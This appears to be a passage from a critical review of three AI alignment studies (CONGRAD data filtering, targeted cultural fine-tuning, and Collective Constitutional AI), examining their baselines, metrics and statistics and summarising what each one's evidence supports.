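The table shows accuracy after five rounds, averaged over ten languages for Global MMLU and eight for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The starting models are Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct.

| Training data | Llama, Global MMLU | Llama, ARC | Gemma, Global MMLU | Gemma, ARC |
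|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.67 | 72.23 | 38.88 | 62.85 |
| All pairs | 49.47 | 72.57 | 40.48 | 64.03 |
| Random half | 49.23 | 72.42 | 39.73 | 63.12 |
| CONGRAD's half | 48.90 | 72.28 | 39.18 | 63.38 |

There is no loss on these averages. But that isn't evidence that the filter helps, because training on all the pairs also caused no loss and ended 0.3 to 1.3 points higher.

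The filter does seem to improve the alignment gain. With GPT-4o as judge, Llama's win rate against its starting model was 73.2% with CONGRAD, 66.5% with all the pairs and 66.3% with a random half. For Gemma, the paper compares CONGRAD's 69.2% with 59.5%, but these scores come from each method's best round, chosen by its results on the same test. In the fifth round, CONGRAD scored 66.4%, and its lead was 6.8 points instead of 9.7.

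A much simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the model's own grades, came fairly close to CONGRAD. It reached 70.6% for Llama. For Gemma in round four, its win rate was 1.5 points lower than CONGRAD's, but its Global MMLU score was 2.2 points higher.

CONGRAD's published ability scores probably belong to the models trained for the preprint. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compressed the updates differently in the preprint, so the filter should have picked somewhat different pairs. The published version reports new win rates for CONGRAD, but the ability scores are identical to the preprint's, to the second decimal, for both models in every round.

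The preprint's win rates are therefore safer to pair with the ability scores, and they allow a rough comparison at equal gain. Llama reached a win rate of about 62% after two rounds with the filter and three without it. At that win rate, the filter had preserved no more ability. Llama scored 49.09 on Global MMLU and 72.37 on ARC with the filter, and 49.14 and 72.51 without it.

The baselines are good by the field's standards. They include the starting model and training on a random half of the data, averaged over three runs. Li and colleagues report that filtering adds about 10% to the running time. They searched several learning rates and length penalties, but don't say whether they ran the same search for every competing filter.

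Both tests are narrower than the claim. They are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether the model's written Korean got worse. Global MMLU includes some mathematics questions, but there is no separate test of mathematics, code or long documents. Hindi, Vietnamese, Russian and four smaller European languages have win rates but no ability scores. Llama's win rates are reassuring because CONGRAD beat training on all pairs in all ten languages, by 1.2 points in Arabic and up to 9.9 in Chinese. But the ability scores are averages, so they could hide a loss in one language.

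The team also did not test for cultural bias, although one of their examples suggests they should have. When asked in Chinese to describe a special dinner, the model preferred its answer about dumplings and a grandmother's recipe to one about roast beef in a jewelled hall, and the filter flagged the pair as a conflict. Li and colleagues call the pair valid data and present its removal as a success, but a filter that regularly drops such pairs could make answers in every language more alike.

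GPT-4o did not supply the preference labels, which counts in the study's favour, but it was the only judge, and the paper reports no length-corrected win rate or check against human raters. The preprint mentions the need for human-annotated data, but the published version's list of limitations omits it. Neither version reports a search for leaked questions, repeated runs of CONGRAD or a threshold for what counts as "minimal". When Gemma trained on all the pairs, its Global MMLU score varied between 39.5 and 40.5 from round to round, so CONGRAD's 0.3-point gain could be noise.

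The evidence supports this much:

Training Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with DPO on only the pairs that CONGRAD keeps did not lower their average accuracy on two multilingual multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o also preferred the resulting answers more often than answers from models trained on all the pairs.

### Fine-tuning on the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that brief fine-tuning "reduces bias by 16.8%" for Bielik-11B, a Polish model. They also tested Gemma3-12B from the United States and Qwen3-4B from China, but fine-tuned only Bielik and Qwen.

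Their target is distribution matching under steering, and they define it well. They divided World Values Survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. (Slovakia stands in for Poland, which the latest survey wave lacks.) Each model answered 100 times as a member of each group. The question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

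distance = (1/9) · Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below.

Before fine-tuning, no model matched its home country best. Gemma and Bielik both came closest to the Chinese groups, with average distances of 0.199 and 0.173. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to the distribution of the Chinese answers, 52% of which are 1, and don't take it as a sign that the models understand China.

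Simple arithmetic supports them. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would be only (2.8 − 1)/9, or 0.20, away. Bielik's 0.173 is barely better than repeating that one number. If half a population answered 1 and half answered 10, every fixed answer would be 0.5 away. Any study that compares countries this way should report the distance for the best fixed answer next to the model's.

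The explanation fits Gemma less well. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, whatever the country. But this distance is always at least the difference between the two averages divided by 9, so a model that answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47, from the Chinese respondents. Either that description or the 0.199 must be wrong.

The shape of the answers can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the human answers are the same before and after. For each model, the researchers picked the five groups it matched worst and trained it on those groups' answers to other survey questions, excluding any about religion. Bielik's five groups were all American, and its distance from them fell by 0.058 on average. Qwen's five were all Chinese, and it matched four of them less well after training.

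Then they checked everyone else, which is the best part of the study. Over the 58 other groups, Bielik's average distance rose by a statistically insignificant 0.019. The breakdown by country is much less comforting. The last two columns below combine the published changes for the five target groups and the others:

| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.250 | +0.077 |
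| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.217 | −0.032 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.277 | −0.011 |
| Average of the three | 0.237 | 0.248 | +0.011 |

Bielik got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. Its new worst match was Chinese men over 65 with little education, at 0.439, compared with 0.365 for its worst group before training. The gap between the best- and worst-matched countries shrank from 0.115 to 0.060. By reporting only this gap, Czolgowski and Iyasele could have claimed that the method nearly halves inequality between countries. Their abstract instead says that fine-tuning "redistributes rather than removes bias".

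They also suggest that Bielik learned patterns in how Americans answer surveys. Later in the paper, they give a simpler explanation that also fits their breakdown, which is that the model learned to give higher numbers for every country. That would make its answers more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, who average 6.7 and 6.4, and less accurate for the Chinese. Training on the same answers with the country removed from the prompt would help separate the two explanations. The study compares the trained model only with the model before training, without a prompting baseline or a mixed-country control.

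The training target is also a concern because it was each group's most common answer. A model that learned it perfectly would never give a minority's answer, so it would not learn the group's distribution of answers. The paper attributes Qwen's high religiosity scores to RLHF, but this is a guess because the paper includes no checkpoint from before RLHF.

A program scores each answer by reading a number from 1 to 10, so no judge is needed. The fine-tuning data excluded religious questions, which rules out the most obvious leak, though the survey's published results may have been in the pretraining data. The researchers corrected for four comparisons, and Bielik's improvement has a corrected p-value of 0.0024. But that test treats five groups as independent evidence when they share one training run, one question and one prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad found that this question gives noisy results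 even in its official wording. The study includes no ability tests, so it can't show whether the training reduced capability.

A fair version of the claim has to include both directions:

In one run, fine-tuning Bielik-11B on American survey answers moved its answers about the importance of God 0.058 closer on average to those of five American groups, and 0.077 further from those of Chinese groups.

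### Collective Constitutional AI: a claim from 2024

The oldest of the three claims, from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), has the cleanest comparison. The researchers asked members of the American public to write and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those principles with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. They reported "lower bias across nine social dimensions" with equivalent performance on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

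The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that they had to be familiar with generative AI. They cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted them into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was

consensus = P(agree | group A) · P(agree | group B)

A statement that 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed with would score 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement needed at least about 72% support in each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a later discussion of the method, objects that the method is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority within either group.

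The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of steps and the random seeds. This is close to a matched comparison, which few papers manage. It isolates the effect of the principles, but not of public participation. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and desired behaviour, and a list with the same emphasis written by Anthropic's staff might have worked equally well.

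| | Public principles | Anthropic's principles | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |

The two trained models score nearly the same, and the 0.4-point difference on GSM8K amounts to about five questions. But the table has no score from before the constitutional training, and Claude Instant can't serve as that baseline because its product-related features could distort a comparison. The results therefore show that the public's principles reduced ability no more than Anthropic's did on two English tests. They don't show how much either set reduced it, if at all.

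The bias test was BBQ, which asks questions about people in situations that don't contain enough information to answer, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model had lower bias scores than the comparison model in all nine categories, with the largest difference for disability. These results all come from the same two models, so they aren't independent, and the 1-in-500 chance of nine coin tosses all landing heads doesn't apply. The paper also gives no margins of error. The public model was less biased than Claude Instant in six of the nine categories.

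In such situations the correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that declines more readily will look less biased. The public model seems to have been readier to decline, since it refused to take a side more often on OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions. Although it was trained on the public's principles, its answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 points less well than the comparison model's did. That may be good behaviour for an assistant, but it would contradict a claim that the model's answers match the distribution of public opinion. BBQ is also limited to social stereotypes and doesn't measure how well a model serves people from different cultures.

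The human ratings are harder to interpret. US-based raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and Huang and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The two models were 2 points apart on helpfulness, or 50.3% to 49.7%. On the other measure, the comparison model scored 22 points higher, or 53.2% to 46.8%. It is unclear which model the raters thought safer, because the table labels this measure "harmfulness", the text calls it harmlessness, and the next sentence says people found the comparison model slightly more *helpful*. The paper calls the difference only just statistically significant. If each comparison counts once, even combining all three pairs of models gives a 95% interval of about ±3.6 percentage points, which is wider than the lead of 3.2 percentage points over an even split.

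Huang and colleagues trained each model once, report no search for leaked questions, and acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow specific principles.

Later authors have overstated the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the public model's performance "equivalent, or even superior". Czolgowski and Iyasele write that MMLU stayed within 0.1% of the "unmodified model", but both models behind that 0.1-point difference had gone through constitutional training.

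What remains is still a worthwhile result:

Two models differed only in the principles used to train them. The one trained on principles from the US public showed less stereotyping on BBQ than the one trained on Anthropic's principles. The two scored within half a point of each other on MMLU and GSM8K.

### The three claims against the steps

| Step | CONGRAD | Targeted fine-tuning | Collective Constitutional AI |
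|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Partly met: no margin for "minimal" | Partly met: precise measure, no minimum gain | Partly met: no margin for "equivalent" |
| Baseline | Partly met: random-half control, unclear tuning | Partly met: starting model only | Partly met: close comparison model, no starting model |
| Data and compute | Met | Partly met: reported, but no rival method to match | Met |
| Tests | Partly met: two multiple-choice tests | Partly met: one question, no ability tests | Partly met: one bias test, two ability tests |
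| Groups | Partly met: win rates by language, ability only on average | Met | Partly met: bias by category, no results by country |
| Judge or raters | Partly met: one judge, not checked against people | Met: exact marking | Partly met: human raters, unclear safety result |
| Contamination | Not reported | Partly met: religious questions kept out of fine-tuning | Not reported |
| Statistics | Partly met: repeats only for the random half | Partly met: corrected tests, one training run | Partly met: error ranges only for human ratings |
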